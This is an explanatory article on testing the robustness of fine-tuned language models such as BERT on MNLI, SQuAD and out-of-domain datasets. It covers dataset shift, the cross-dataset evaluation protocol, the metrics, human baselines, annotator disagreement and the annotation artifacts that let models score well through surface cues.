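# Testing the robustness of pretrained language models with MNLI, SQuAD and out-of-domain datasets

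## The two tasks and the idea of testing on data from another source

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy" are labeled neutral, because a lacto-vegetarian eats dairy but not necessarily out of a love of cheese. The same premise would entail "I don't eat beef" and contradict "I eat steak every week". *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) gives the neutral pair as a random example from the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), which has about 433,000 such pairs. One of the four annotators who checked the pair chose entailment, but the correct label is the one that most annotators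 chose.

Extractive question answering means answering a question by selecting a span of words from a given passage. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduce the Stanford Question Answering Dataset with a passage on meteorology that defines precipitation as "any product of the condensation of atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the correct answer is "gravity". They note that a system has to find the right clause and then interpret "under" as naming a cause, not a place.

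Researchers have most often used MNLI and SQuAD to train and score pretrained language models on these two tasks. A model can do well on a dataset's own test examples by using patterns specific to that dataset, so researchers also test the trained model on data from other sources without training it further.

The training has two stages. In pretraining, a large neural network learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a large amount of ordinary text, which needs no annotators. In fine-tuning, researchers continue the training on labelled examples of one task, usually after adding a small output layer. Fine-tuning normally adjusts the pretrained parameters along with the new ones. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the usual example. For NLI, its added layer turns the network's representation of the sentence pair into three probabilities, one per label. For question answering, the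 layer scores each word in the passage both as a possible start and as a possible end of the answer, and the model returns the span with the best combined score.

### What a held-out score estimates

In *Analysis methods in NLP*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Potts describes the standard evaluation. Researchers create a dataset from a single process, split it into training and test sets, develop the system on the training set, and measure accuracy on the test set only after all development is over. Rajpurkar and colleagues followed this pattern with 536 Wikipedia articles, randomly assigning 80% to training, 10% to development (also called validation) and 10% to test. Williams and colleagues drew 2,000 test examples at random from each of ten genres of English. Only five of those genres supply training pairs, so only the "matched" half of the MNLI test data fits the standard pattern exactly.

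Write P for the distribution that the training examples come from. P is much narrower than "English". It covers whatever this procedure, with these source texts, instructions and annotators, would go on producing if someone kept it running. Let x be an input (a premise and hypothesis, or a passage and question), y the correct output, f the fine-tuned model, and s a scoring function that gives, for NLI, 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. The held-out score estimates the expected score on P:

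$$A_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,s(f(x),y)\,]$$

If a model has accuracy a on n independent test examples, the standard error of that accuracy is the square root of a(1 − a)/n. For 10,000 NLI pairs and an accuracy of 84%, this is about 0.4 percentage points, so sampling error rarely matters when models differ by several points. The formula underestimates the error for SQuAD because its 10,570 development questions cover only 48 articles, and questions about the same article are not independent.

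Test data from the same process as the fine-tuning data are in-domain (ID). Test data for the same task from another source, genre or collection process are out-of-domain (OOD). If Q is the distribution behind the OOD data, an OOD score estimates A_Q(f) rather than A_P(f). A high A_P(f) does not guarantee any minimum value of A_Q(f), because Q may give most of its weight to inputs that are very rare under P.

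Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, split the gap between two observed scores into parts. Let S be the original test set, from P, and S′ the new one, from Q. Their decomposition, written here for scores where they use losses, is

$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_P) + (A_P - A_Q) + (A_Q - A_{S'})$$

The term A_S − A_P is the adaptivity gap. It grows if developers have used the test set so often to choose between models that the chosen models score higher on it than they would on fresh data from the same distribution. The middle term is the effect of changing the distribution, which robustness tests aim to measure. The last is sampling error in the new test set. To measure the adaptivity gap, Miller and colleagues repeated SQuAD's construction on fresh Wikipedia articles and ran more than 100 models from the public SQuAD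 leaderboard on the new test set. Scores on the new set differed from the old by 1.5 points on average in F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer that runs from 0 to 100. The relationship between old and new scores was also close to linear across the whole range of models, with each extra point on the old set corresponding to about 0.92 of a point on the new. If years of reuse had led to overfitting, the new scores should have levelled off while the old ones kept rising. For SQuAD, then, a drop of ten or fifteen points on another source is very unlikely to come from overfitting to the test set.

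Out-of-domain data come from a different source than the fine-tuning data, but they are not necessarily harder. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that BERT, fine-tuned only on MNLI's telephone conversations, scored 81.4% on held-out telephone pairs, 80.8% on face-to-face conversations and 82.3% on letters, slightly above its telephone score. Out-of-domain data can also resemble text used in pretraining. BERT's pretraining text included English Wikipedia, so a Wikipedia passage can be out-of-domain for the fine-tuned task and still be similar to text the model was trained on.

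### How the other distribution can differ

A joint distribution over inputs and outputs factors as P(x)P(y|x), where P(x) is the probability of each input and P(y|x) is the labelling rule, the probability of each output given the input. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use this factorisation and its reverse, P(y)P(x|y), to classify the ways Q can differ from P.

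In covariate shift, Q(x) differs from P(x), but the rule relating inputs to answers stays the same, so Q(y|x) equals P(y|x). Miller and colleagues came close to a pure case when they applied SQuAD's question-writing procedure to New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews, keeping the instructions and interface nearly the same. Under this kind of shift, the model's chance of being right on any particular input stays the same, and its average score changes only because Q weights the inputs differently. A lower score therefore means that Q gives more weight to inputs on which the model was already weak, even if P contained too few of them for anyone to notice.

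A change in label frequencies has no factor of its own in P(x)P(y|x), but it does in P(y)P(x|y), where P(y) can change while P(x|y) stays fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this prior probability shift, and they reserve the term for problems in which the label comes first and gives rise to the input. MNLI fits this description rather well, because the annotators received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. This procedure also makes the three labels equally common in the raw data. Other NLI datasets have other proportions. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, MNLI's predecessor, whose premises are image captions. The paper compares SNLI with SICK, an older and partly machine-made corpus, after merging neutral and contradiction into one class of non-entailment. A classifier that always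 answers "non-entailment" scores 66% on SNLI and 71% on SICK. Label proportions also affect the scores of more serious models. If a model were right on 90% of non-entailment pairs and 70% of entailment pairs in both corpora, it would score 83.2% with SNLI's proportions and 84.2% with SICK's, though it is no better at either kind of pair.

The labelling rule itself can change too, so that the same input deserves a different output. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences that each report the sinking of a boat, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. If both sentences describe one event, they contradict each other; if they may describe two events, the pair is neutral. Neither reading is wrong, and each dataset has to settle on one. SNLI's annotators wrote about a single photographed scene, which favours contradiction. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing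 the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, found that SICK seems to have a narrower notion of contradiction, closer to the logical one. In one of their examples a cowboy is riding a horse and cornering a barrel, and in the hypothesis a cowgirl is doing so. SICK's label is neutral, and a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI predicted contradiction. By the one-event reading that is a defensible answer, and counting it as a failure to understand the sentences would be a mistake. (SICK is not consistent on the point. In another pair from the same error analysis the child on a slide is blond in one sentence and dark-haired in the other, and there the label is contradiction.)

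The names for these changes are easy to confuse. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call a change in P(y|x) concept shift. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) call it label shift in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of more than 400 papers, but many other authors use that term for a change in label frequencies.

Existing datasets usually differ in more than one way. MNLI and SICK have different source texts, label proportions and notions of contradiction, so a drop in accuracy from one to the other cannot be attributed to any single difference without further analysis. A new test set that varies only one thing, as in the SQuAD replications, makes the cause of a drop easier to identify but requires collecting new data.

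### Zero-shot transfer and its rules

Zero-shot transfer means fine-tuning a model on one dataset and testing it on another, with no examples from the second used for training or model selection. A newer and now more common use of "zero-shot" is for prompting, where the evaluator gives a language model an instruction, such as "Does the first sentence imply the second?", without fine-tuning it on the task. The term is also used for cross-lingual transfer, where the language changes between training and test. Zero-shot transfer and zero-shot prompting are easy to confuse but measure different things. In zero-shot transfer, the evaluator chose the fine-tuning data and can say how the test data differ from them. Prompting involves no fine-tuning set to compare with, and, as Hupkes and colleagues point out, researchers often have no access to the model's training data, so they assume a shift that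 they cannot check.

The cross-dataset protocol has a few rules:

1. Fine-tune on the source dataset's training set only.
2. Choose the checkpoint (the saved state of the model at some point in training), the learning rate and every other setting on ID validation data.
3. Keep all target examples out of training, including unlabelled ones. Adjusting a model to the target's text is domain adaptation, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a separate problem.
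4. Decide in advance how the source's outputs map onto the target's. A three-label NLI model needs a rule for two-label data, normally that neutral and contradiction both count as non-entailment.
5. Run the frozen model once on the target test set, and report the ID score of the same checkpoint beside the OOD score.

The rule about checkpoints is the easiest to break without noticing. Suppose ten checkpoints score the same on ID validation data but differ by several points on the target data. Picking the one that does best on target validation data uses target labels to choose the model, and the reported score is then partly luck. Hendrycks and colleagues tuned their non-Transformer models to do as well as possible on ID validation data, in line with the rule. MNLI's test labels are not public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report their MNLI scores on the development set. Wherever that set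 is also used to choose the checkpoint, the ID score comes out slightly too high.

Their results also show why an OOD score should be compared with more than one other score. BERT fine-tuned on MNLI scored 84.0% on MNLI and 80.4% on SNLI, a loss of only 3.6 points. But BERT fine-tuned on SNLI scored 90.4% on SNLI, 10 points higher than the transferred model. SNLI is the easier dataset, which is not apparent from comparing a model only with its own ID score. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024) reports a similar pattern across several large NLI collections, where the best score on a test set usually came from training on the matching training set.

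Researchers apply the protocol to three kinds of test set. An out-of-domain set holds examples of the same task from another source, genre or collection process, such as SQuAD-style questions about Reddit posts. A diagnostic set holds items on which the intended rule and a named shortcut, such as "predict entailment whenever the two sentences share their words", give different answers. An adversarial set holds items that people or programs wrote, altered or selected because models got them wrong. In Potts's outlines of standard and adversarial evaluation, the last step is to report the result as an estimate of the system's capacity to generalise, although the two results come from different distributions. Diagnostic and adversarial items are not a random sample of text that people produce for other reasons, so 30% accuracy on them does not predict 30% accuracy on ordinary documents.

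## How MNLI and SQuAD were built and what their scores measure

Williams and colleagues took MNLI's method almost unchanged from SNLI. For SNLI, Bowman and colleagues showed crowdworkers the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph itself, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", their sample answers were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The three new captions became hypotheses labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction, respectively. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs, roughly a hundred times as many as in earlier corpora of the kind.

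But captions are short and concrete, and much of what makes inference difficult is rare in them. Williams and colleagues found modal verbs such as "should" in fewer than 1% of SNLI's development pairs and in 28% of MNLI's. Verbs of belief such as "know" appeared in under 1% of SNLI's pairs and 19% of MNLI's, and negation in 5% and 31%.

For variety, MNLI's premises come from ten sources. Five supply training pairs: fiction, government documents, articles from *Slate* magazine, telephone conversations and travel guides. The other five appear only in the development and test sets: the 9/11 Commission's report, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction from Oxford University Press, and short posts about linguistics from *Verbatim*. As in SNLI, annotators wrote one hypothesis for each label, but the 387 who worked on MNLI wrote about "the situation or event in the line" instead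 of a photo. The "matched" development and test sets cover the five training genres, and the "mismatched" sets cover the other five. Each of these four sets has 10,000 pairs.

Four more workers then labelled each development and test pair. A label with at least three of the five votes, counting the author's, becomes the gold label, which evaluators treat as correct. About 1.8% of pairs have no such majority, and Williams and colleagues advise leaving them out of standard evaluations. Training pairs were not checked this way and carry only their author's label. The majority overruled the author on 5.6% of the checked pairs, so a similar share of the training labels is probably wrong by the standard of the test set.

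### Why the mismatched set is only a mild shift

Models do almost as well on the mismatched genres as on the matched ones. ESIM, one of the strongest NLI models before BERT, scored 72.3% on the matched test set and 72.1% on the mismatched set. Williams and colleagues expected the gap to widen once models could fit the training genres more closely. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports a slightly wider gap for the larger version of BERT, which scored 86.7% on matched genres and 85.9% on mismatched ones. The standard error of that difference is about half a point, so part of it may be chance.

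One reason is that the same pool of workers wrote hypotheses for all ten genres, following the same three-part request. They received identical instructions for face-to-face and telephone conversations, and another single set of instructions covered the Oxford University Press texts, the *Verbatim* texts and three of the training genres.

But a shared procedure does not by itself make transfer easy. SNLI's workers followed nearly the same procedure as MNLI's, yet ESIM scored only 60.7% on SNLI when trained on MNLI, against 86.7% when trained on SNLI. The text of MNLI's unseen genres is also similar to that of its training genres. When Williams and colleagues trained a simple model only on telephone conversations, it scored 63% on face-to-face conversations, nearly a percentage point higher than on telephone conversations.

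One result hints at a larger effect. Nangia and Bowman had five new annotators label a sample of test pairs. Where all five agreed, BERT scored 96.4% for matched pairs and 90.8% for mismatched pairs. This comparison uses fewer than 500 pairs, so a larger sample could easily give a smaller gap.

The mismatched score is therefore useful for checking that a model has not learned the vocabulary of particular genres, but much less useful for detecting habits in how annotators write. If annotators tend to write contradictions in a recognisable way, they will do so for letters as well as travel guides, and a model that relies on the habit will not score lower on the mismatched set.

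### SQuAD 1.1 and the unanswerable questions of SQuAD 2.0

Crowdworkers wrote SQuAD's questions while looking at the paragraphs that contained the answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues asked them to spend four minutes on each Wikipedia paragraph, write up to five questions about it and highlight the answer to each. They encouraged the workers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting from the paragraph.

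These measures did make the questions differ somewhat from the text. In a hand-checked sample of 192 development questions, 64% had a different syntactic structure from the sentence with the answer, and 33% used a synonym for an important word. Only 14% required the reader to combine sentences. This is unsurprising, because the writers had the paragraph in front of them and would naturally ask about something it answers. A person looking for information does not know whether a page contains the answer or how the page would phrase it.

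Almost all the questions in SQuAD 1.1, the version that most researchers used, have an answer in the paragraph. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that a model can therefore choose the span that seems most related to the question, without checking whether the text supports that answer.

Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its paragraph. SQuAD 2.0 removed this guarantee by adding questions that the paragraph cannot answer. Crowdworkers wrote these after seeing the original articles and questions. Each new question had to mention things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph about conservation law mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whale hunting and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" and the plausible wrong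 answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

The workers wrote 53,775 unanswerable questions, which make up a third of SQuAD 2.0's training set and about half of its development and test sets. These questions were harder for models than automatically generated ones. The best of three models scored 67.6 F1 on the development set, but 83.0 and 89.6 on versions whose unanswerable questions were generated by two automatic methods. However, when Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang inspected 100 of the workers' questions, they found that seven could be answered from the paragraph.

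Crowdworkers wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions to mislead models, but its test set is still in-domain for a model fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, because the training set contains questions of the same kind. The test set is a different task for a model fine-tuned on SQuAD 1.1, which was not trained to decline to answer.

### Exact match and token F1

SQuAD has two scores, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the model's answer is identical to one of the reference answers. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let p be the number of words in the model's answer, r the number in the reference answer, and o the number they have in common. Precision is o/p, recall is o/r, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

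$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{o}{p} \cdot \frac{o}{r}}{\frac{o}{p} + \frac{o}{r}} = \frac{2o}{p+r}$$

Development and test questions in SQuAD have at least three human answers. The scorer computes F1 between the model's answer and each human answer, keeps the highest score, and averages these scores over all questions.

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention two annotators who chose different boundaries, "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Suppose the longer phrase is the only reference and a model answers "monsoon trough". Scoring ignores "the", so the reference has four words and the model's answer has two, both of which are in the reference. Exact match is 0, and F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 4), or about 0.67. If another annotator had highlighted "monsoon trough", both scores would be 1.

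F1 can give a harmless boundary difference and a factual error the same score. If the reference is "19 October 1512" and the model answers "12 October 1512", two of the three words match and F1 is again 0.67, although the date is wrong.

On the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, a program scores 1 for declining to answer and 0 for giving any answer, under both exact match and F1. A program that declines every question gets 48.9 on the test set, because 4,332 of the 8,862 questions are unanswerable. The same F1 means much less on SQuAD 2.0 than on SQuAD 1.1, where random guessing scores about 4.

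### What the human baselines measure

| Dataset | Training | Development | Test | Trivial baseline | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,152 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 34.3% (most frequent label) | none comparable |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 36.5% matched, 35.6% mismatched (most frequent label) | 92.0% matched, 92.8% mismatched |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 87,599 | 10,570 | 9,533 | 4.3 F1 (random guess, version 1.0) | 82.3 exact match, 91.2 F1 |
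| SQuAD 2.0 | 130,319 | 11,873 | 8,862 | 48.9 F1 (always decline) | 86.9 exact match, 89.5 F1 |

Human scores on SQuAD depend heavily on how researchers collected them, and published estimates of human F1 differ by more than ten points. For the first release, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one annotator's answer as the prediction and the other annotators' answers as references. Humans scored 77.0 exact match and 86.8 F1 on the test set by this method. The leaderboard for version 1.1 lists 82.3 and 91.2. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a competing dataset, used another method and reports a human F1 of 80.7 on SQuAD.

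Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang thought that scoring one person's answers probably underestimated human accuracy, so for SQuAD 2.0 they took a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question. Human exact match is higher on SQuAD 2.0 than on SQuAD 1.1, even though the new questions are meant to be difficult. Voting accounts for part of the increase. Another likely cause is that half the questions have no answer span, so people can't get the boundaries wrong on them.

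Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) reports that the annotators behind the SQuAD 1.1 human baseline had about 24 seconds per question and earned about six cents per answer. It quotes the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, who says that the human evaluation was meant to check the quality of the dataset, not to measure people's abilities. In one of its examples, a vague question about the home of the Scottish Parliament lowered the human score because one person answered "Edinburgh" and two others answered "Scottish Parliament building".

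For MNLI, Nangia and Bowman trained crowdworkers on 20 examples and took the majority label of five workers on each test pair. They sampled at most 500 pairs, so their 92.0% human baseline has a standard error of at least 1.2 points. They call the estimate conservative because more practice would probably have raised it. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that human baselines of this kind are too unreliable to support claims that a model is better than people.

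### Leaderboards and the passing of the human baselines

Two public leaderboards made MNLI and SQuAD standard benchmarks. In 2018, Wang, Singh and colleagues released *GLUE*, a collection of nine English sentence-understanding tasks with a website that scores uploaded predictions and ranks systems by their average score. The tasks include MNLI and QNLI, a version of SQuAD in which the model is given a question and a sentence and predicts whether the sentence contains the answer. Stanford University ran the SQuAD leaderboard more strictly, requiring researchers to submit the model itself, which the organisers then ran on a hidden test set.

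Exact match on SQuAD 1.1 was the first human baseline that models beat. In January 2018 a model from Alibaba scored 82.44 and one from Microsoft scored 82.650, compared with 82.304 for humans, according to Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). Alibaba's margin corresponds to about 13 of the 9,533 test questions.

According to Stanford University's leaderboard, a system first passed the human F1 score of 91.221 on SQuAD 1.1 in September 2018. The system was nlnet, a Microsoft Research Asia ensemble, which combined the outputs of several models. It scored 0.02 points below the human score on 9 September and passed it on 26 September with 91.677. An ensemble of BERT models reached 93.160 nine days later.

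On 20 March 2019, about nine months after SQuAD 2.0 was released, a BERT-based ensemble from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company iFLYTEK became the first system to pass the human scores on both exact match and F1. It did so narrowly, with 87.147 exact match and 89.474 F1. By mid-2021, the best entries scored 93.2 F1 on SQuAD 2.0 and 95.7 F1 on SQuAD 1.1.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported an average GLUE score of 80.5, 7.7 points above the previous best. By May 2019 the leading system, a BERT variant trained on several tasks together, scored 83.9, compared with a human average of 87.1. XLNet, from Google and Carnegie Mellon University, passed the human average that summer with 88.4. Matching humans on MNLI was harder. The May 2019 leader was still 4.1 points below the human score on the matched set and 5.4 below on the mismatched set, although it was well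 ahead of the human annotators on GLUE's paraphrase tasks.

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer usefully separates them. Models can saturate a benchmark without having solved the underlying task, or even being better than people at the test. Nangia and Bowman's annotators had 20 examples of each task, while BERT had hundreds of thousands for some tasks and could learn conventions that no instruction sheet explains. Consistent with this explanation, BERT's matched accuracy on MNLI fell from 86.7% to 61.8% when they fine-tuned it on only 500 examples.

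The same advantage probably helps on SQuAD. A model trained on 87,599 highlighted answers can learn where annotators usually start and end an answer, and so score higher on exact match.

### The limit that disagreement sets on accuracy

A model cannot reliably predict a gold label that depends on which five annotators happened to vote. All five votes agree on 58.2% of the checked pairs in MNLI and 58.3% in SNLI. Individual votes in MNLI match the gold label 88.7% of the time. If that average covers only the pairs that have a gold label, the two MNLI percentages imply that about 15% of all checked pairs got their label from just three of the five votes.

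Annotators agree least on the neutral label. Bowman and colleagues measured agreement in SNLI with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. One SNLI premise describes a smiling woman in a costume holding an umbrella, and the hypothesis is that a happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella. Three annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. The label is debatable because a smile suggests happiness without proving it, and the costume could be of any kind.

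The effect on accuracy can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose a share q of all potential annotators would choose label A for some pair and the rest would choose B. The probability that five random annotators produce a majority for A is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} q^k (1-q)^{5-k}$$

This is 99% if q is 0.9, but only 68% if q is 0.6. Even a model that always predicted the more popular label among people in general would be wrong on about a third of the pairs with a 60–40 split.

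If the best possible model were right on 70% of MNLI's three-vote pairs and 98% of the rest, its accuracy would be about 94%. The assumed percentages are illustrative, but they show that a score in the low nineties may leave little room for improvement. Min, Yang and Wein report in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) that GPT-4o, prompted without fine-tuning, already scores 91% on the matched development set.

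In 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski collected many more judgments per sentence pair and found that disagreement often persisted, which suggests that carelessness was not its only cause. A year later, Yixin Nie and colleagues released ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels for each of several thousand pairs. Models were almost perfect on pairs where people agreed strongly, but close to chance where people were most divided. Accuracy against a single gold label hides this difference because an error on a divided pair counts the same as an error on an obvious one.

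Nangia and Bowman found that the human score on MNLI rose from 92.0% to 98.5% on the matched set, and from 92.8% to 99.2% on the mismatched set, when they counted only the pairs on which their five new annotators agreed. Most of the human "errors" therefore came from pairs on which the annotators disagreed.

SQuAD's scoring allows for disagreement somewhat better because it accepts several reference answers. Some questions still have no single right answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked a sample by hand and, for 6.1% of it, either found the question ambiguous or disagreed with the crowdworkers' answer. One such question asks for "the main goal" of criminal punishment when the passage describes only "a major goal".

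### What a high score on each dataset establishes

A high MNLI score shows that a model can predict the label most crowdworkers would choose for sentences that other crowdworkers wrote for the dataset, but not how the model does this. One of Williams and colleagues' baselines represents each sentence as the sum of its word vectors, so it has no information about word order, yet it scores 64.8% on the matched test set, against 36.5% for always choosing the most frequent label. A model can therefore label many MNLI pairs correctly without knowing who did what to whom. Some of the cues it can use are annotation artifacts, which are patterns in the hypotheses that predict the label even without the premise.

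A high SQuAD 1.1 score shows that a model can find an answer and mark its boundaries in a short Wikipedia paragraph that almost certainly contains one. Extracting the exact answer was harder than finding the right sentence. Rajpurkar and colleagues' logistic regression baseline, a simple classifier with hand-designed features, chose the right sentence 79.3% of the time but got only about 40% of answers exactly right.

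A high score on SQuAD 1.1 does not show that a model can detect when a passage lacks the answer. The best system that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang tested scored 85.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1, but the same architecture, retrained with unanswerable questions, scored 66.3 F1 on SQuAD 2.0.

A high score on SQuAD 2.0 is better evidence that a model checks its answers against the text, but only for the kinds of unanswerable question that the dataset's writers produced. Half of the 100 unanswerable questions sampled were made by adding or removing a negation, using an antonym, or swapping a name, number or date. A model could learn to spot these mismatches and still answer too readily when a real reader asks about something the page never mentions.

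## High scores from surface cues

SNLI's and MNLI's annotators wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise. They could do this quickly for almost any premise by making it vaguer for an entailment, adding a plausible detail for a neutral sentence, and inserting a negation for a contradiction. These habits leave annotation artifacts in the hypotheses.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, show all three habits with one SNLI premise, "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". The entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock". The neutral one adds that she is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family", and the contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. Their sample answers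 for the two dogs in a field used "animals" for the dogs and "outdoors" for the field, and both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words that most strongly indicate entailment in SNLI.

To find such words, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word w and label l:

$$\text{PMI}(w,l) = \log\frac{p(w,l)}{p(w)\,p(l)}$$

The pointwise mutual information between a word and a label is 0 if the two are independent and positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. In MNLI, "some", "something" and "sometimes" indicate entailment; "because", "popular" and "many" indicate neutral; and negations such as "no", "never" and "nothing" indicate contradiction.

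Other cues come from the source texts. SNLI's captions mostly describe activities, so an annotator can contradict nearly any of them by writing that the person is sleeping. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) counted 108 occurrences of "sleeping", 88% of them in contradictions. All 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were also in contradictions.

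But no single word reveals the label of many examples. Of the five words that most strongly indicate contradiction in MNLI, even the most common appears in only 7.6% of contradictions, so a classifier has to combine many cues to do well.

### Predicting the label without the premise

A hypothesis-only baseline is an NLI classifier that is given only the hypothesis, without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained one using fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. Poliak and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which processes the words in order. Neither classifier used a pretrained language model, but both were far more accurate than always choosing the most frequent label.

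| Test data | Most frequent label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The scores are only 1.6 and 0.3 points lower on MNLI's mismatched genres than on the matched ones, so the annotators' habits carry over almost completely to new genres.

Guessing already gets a third of MNLI pairs right, so Gururangan and colleagues overstate the reach of artifacts when they conclude that artifacts are enough to classify more than half of the dataset correctly. If artifacts reveal the label for a share k of the pairs and the classifier guesses among three labels for the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/3. An accuracy of 53.9% then corresponds to a k of about 0.31. The same calculation gives about 0.5 for SNLI. These rough estimates could be too low,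 because a stronger classifier might find cues that fastText misses. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a hypothesis-only model built on ELECTRA, a pretrained network.

A hypothesis-only score above chance doesn't always come from artifacts. Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, and it did better than always choosing the most frequent label on six. In one of these, a program had generated sentences such as "Experts were sentient" from annotations about the participants in an event. The model scored 86.6%, against 65.4% for the most frequent label and 80.6% for the best published system. It did so partly by using knowledge about the world, such as that experts are sentient and campaigns are not, rather than quirks of the annotators. On SICK, whose annotators only judged ready-made pairs, the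 model did no better than always choosing the most frequent label.

### Easy and hard subsets

Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an "easy" subset of pairs that their fastText classifier labelled correctly and a "hard" subset of the rest. They trained three strong NLI models of the time on the full training data. The best, DIIN, scored 77.0% on the matched MNLI test set, 87.6% on its easy subset and 64.1% on its hard subset. On SNLI it scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy subset and 72.7% on the hard subset.

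They infer that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". The hard score does suggest the full score overstates DIIN's ability, but 64.1% is high for a subset on which the fastText classifier scores zero by construction. DIIN must have used information that fastText did not have, probably from the premise.

The hard subset is likely to be difficult for other reasons as well. When other annotators overruled a pair's writer, the hypothesis still contains cues for the label its writer intended. The classifier will tend to predict that label and be wrong, so disputed pairs are more likely to end up in the hard subset. Some of the 23.5-point gap between DIIN's two scores may reflect debatable labels.

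Deleting the easy pairs from the training data would not solve the problem. If researchers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and become a cue for those labels. Easy pairs also contain real inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues point out that artifacts don't make any single example wrong. The problem is how often each kind of sentence occurs with each label, and they suggest balancing the cues across labels instead.

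### Partial input and matching rules in SQuAD

SQuAD 1.1 has no cue as strong as those in MNLI's hypotheses. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained QANet, then one of the best SQuAD models, with either the question or the passage made useless. To test the passage alone, they paired each passage with a random question but kept the original answer. To test the question alone, they replaced each passage with random words and scattered the answers to its questions among them. QANet scored 79.1 F1 with the normal data, 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question, about the same as random guessing. A question rarely reveals which span answers it, whereas an NLI model has only three labels to choose from.

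Kaushik and Lipton praise SQuAD for its unusually careful design. However, their test can only detect shortcuts that ignore either the question or the passage. It can miss shortcuts that use both but still require very little reading comprehension.

*Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) describes a rule that selects a span of the type the question asks for, close to words from the question. In the paper's example, the question is "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" and the passage names two palaces and the church, each followed by its dates. The rule selects 1688–1692 because it is a time and appears next to the church's name, although a full answer seems to require combining several sentences.

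They built a simple model around this rule. It had no information about word order beyond the neighbourhood of each span, and it scored 56.2 F1 on SQuAD's development set. Their second model, FastQA, is a recurrent network whose input marks every passage word that also appears in the question. In an early version, adding a yes-or-no marker of this kind raised F1 from 58.2 to 71.8. The finished model scored 77.1 F1 on the test set, less than a point below the best single model on the leaderboard at the time.

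Weissenborn and colleagues then inspected some of FastQA's answers and found that the rule accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers and 35 of 55 errors. They conclude that FastQA, and probably other models, mostly learn the rule. The correct answers are weak evidence for this, because a careful reader would also choose a span of the right type near the question's words. The errors are stronger evidence. For example, when asked for the date of Fresno's record low temperature, FastQA gave the date of the record high, which has the right type and appears near "Fresno". But these errors come from one model, whose designers gave it the markers that the rule requires, so they are weak evidence about how other models work.

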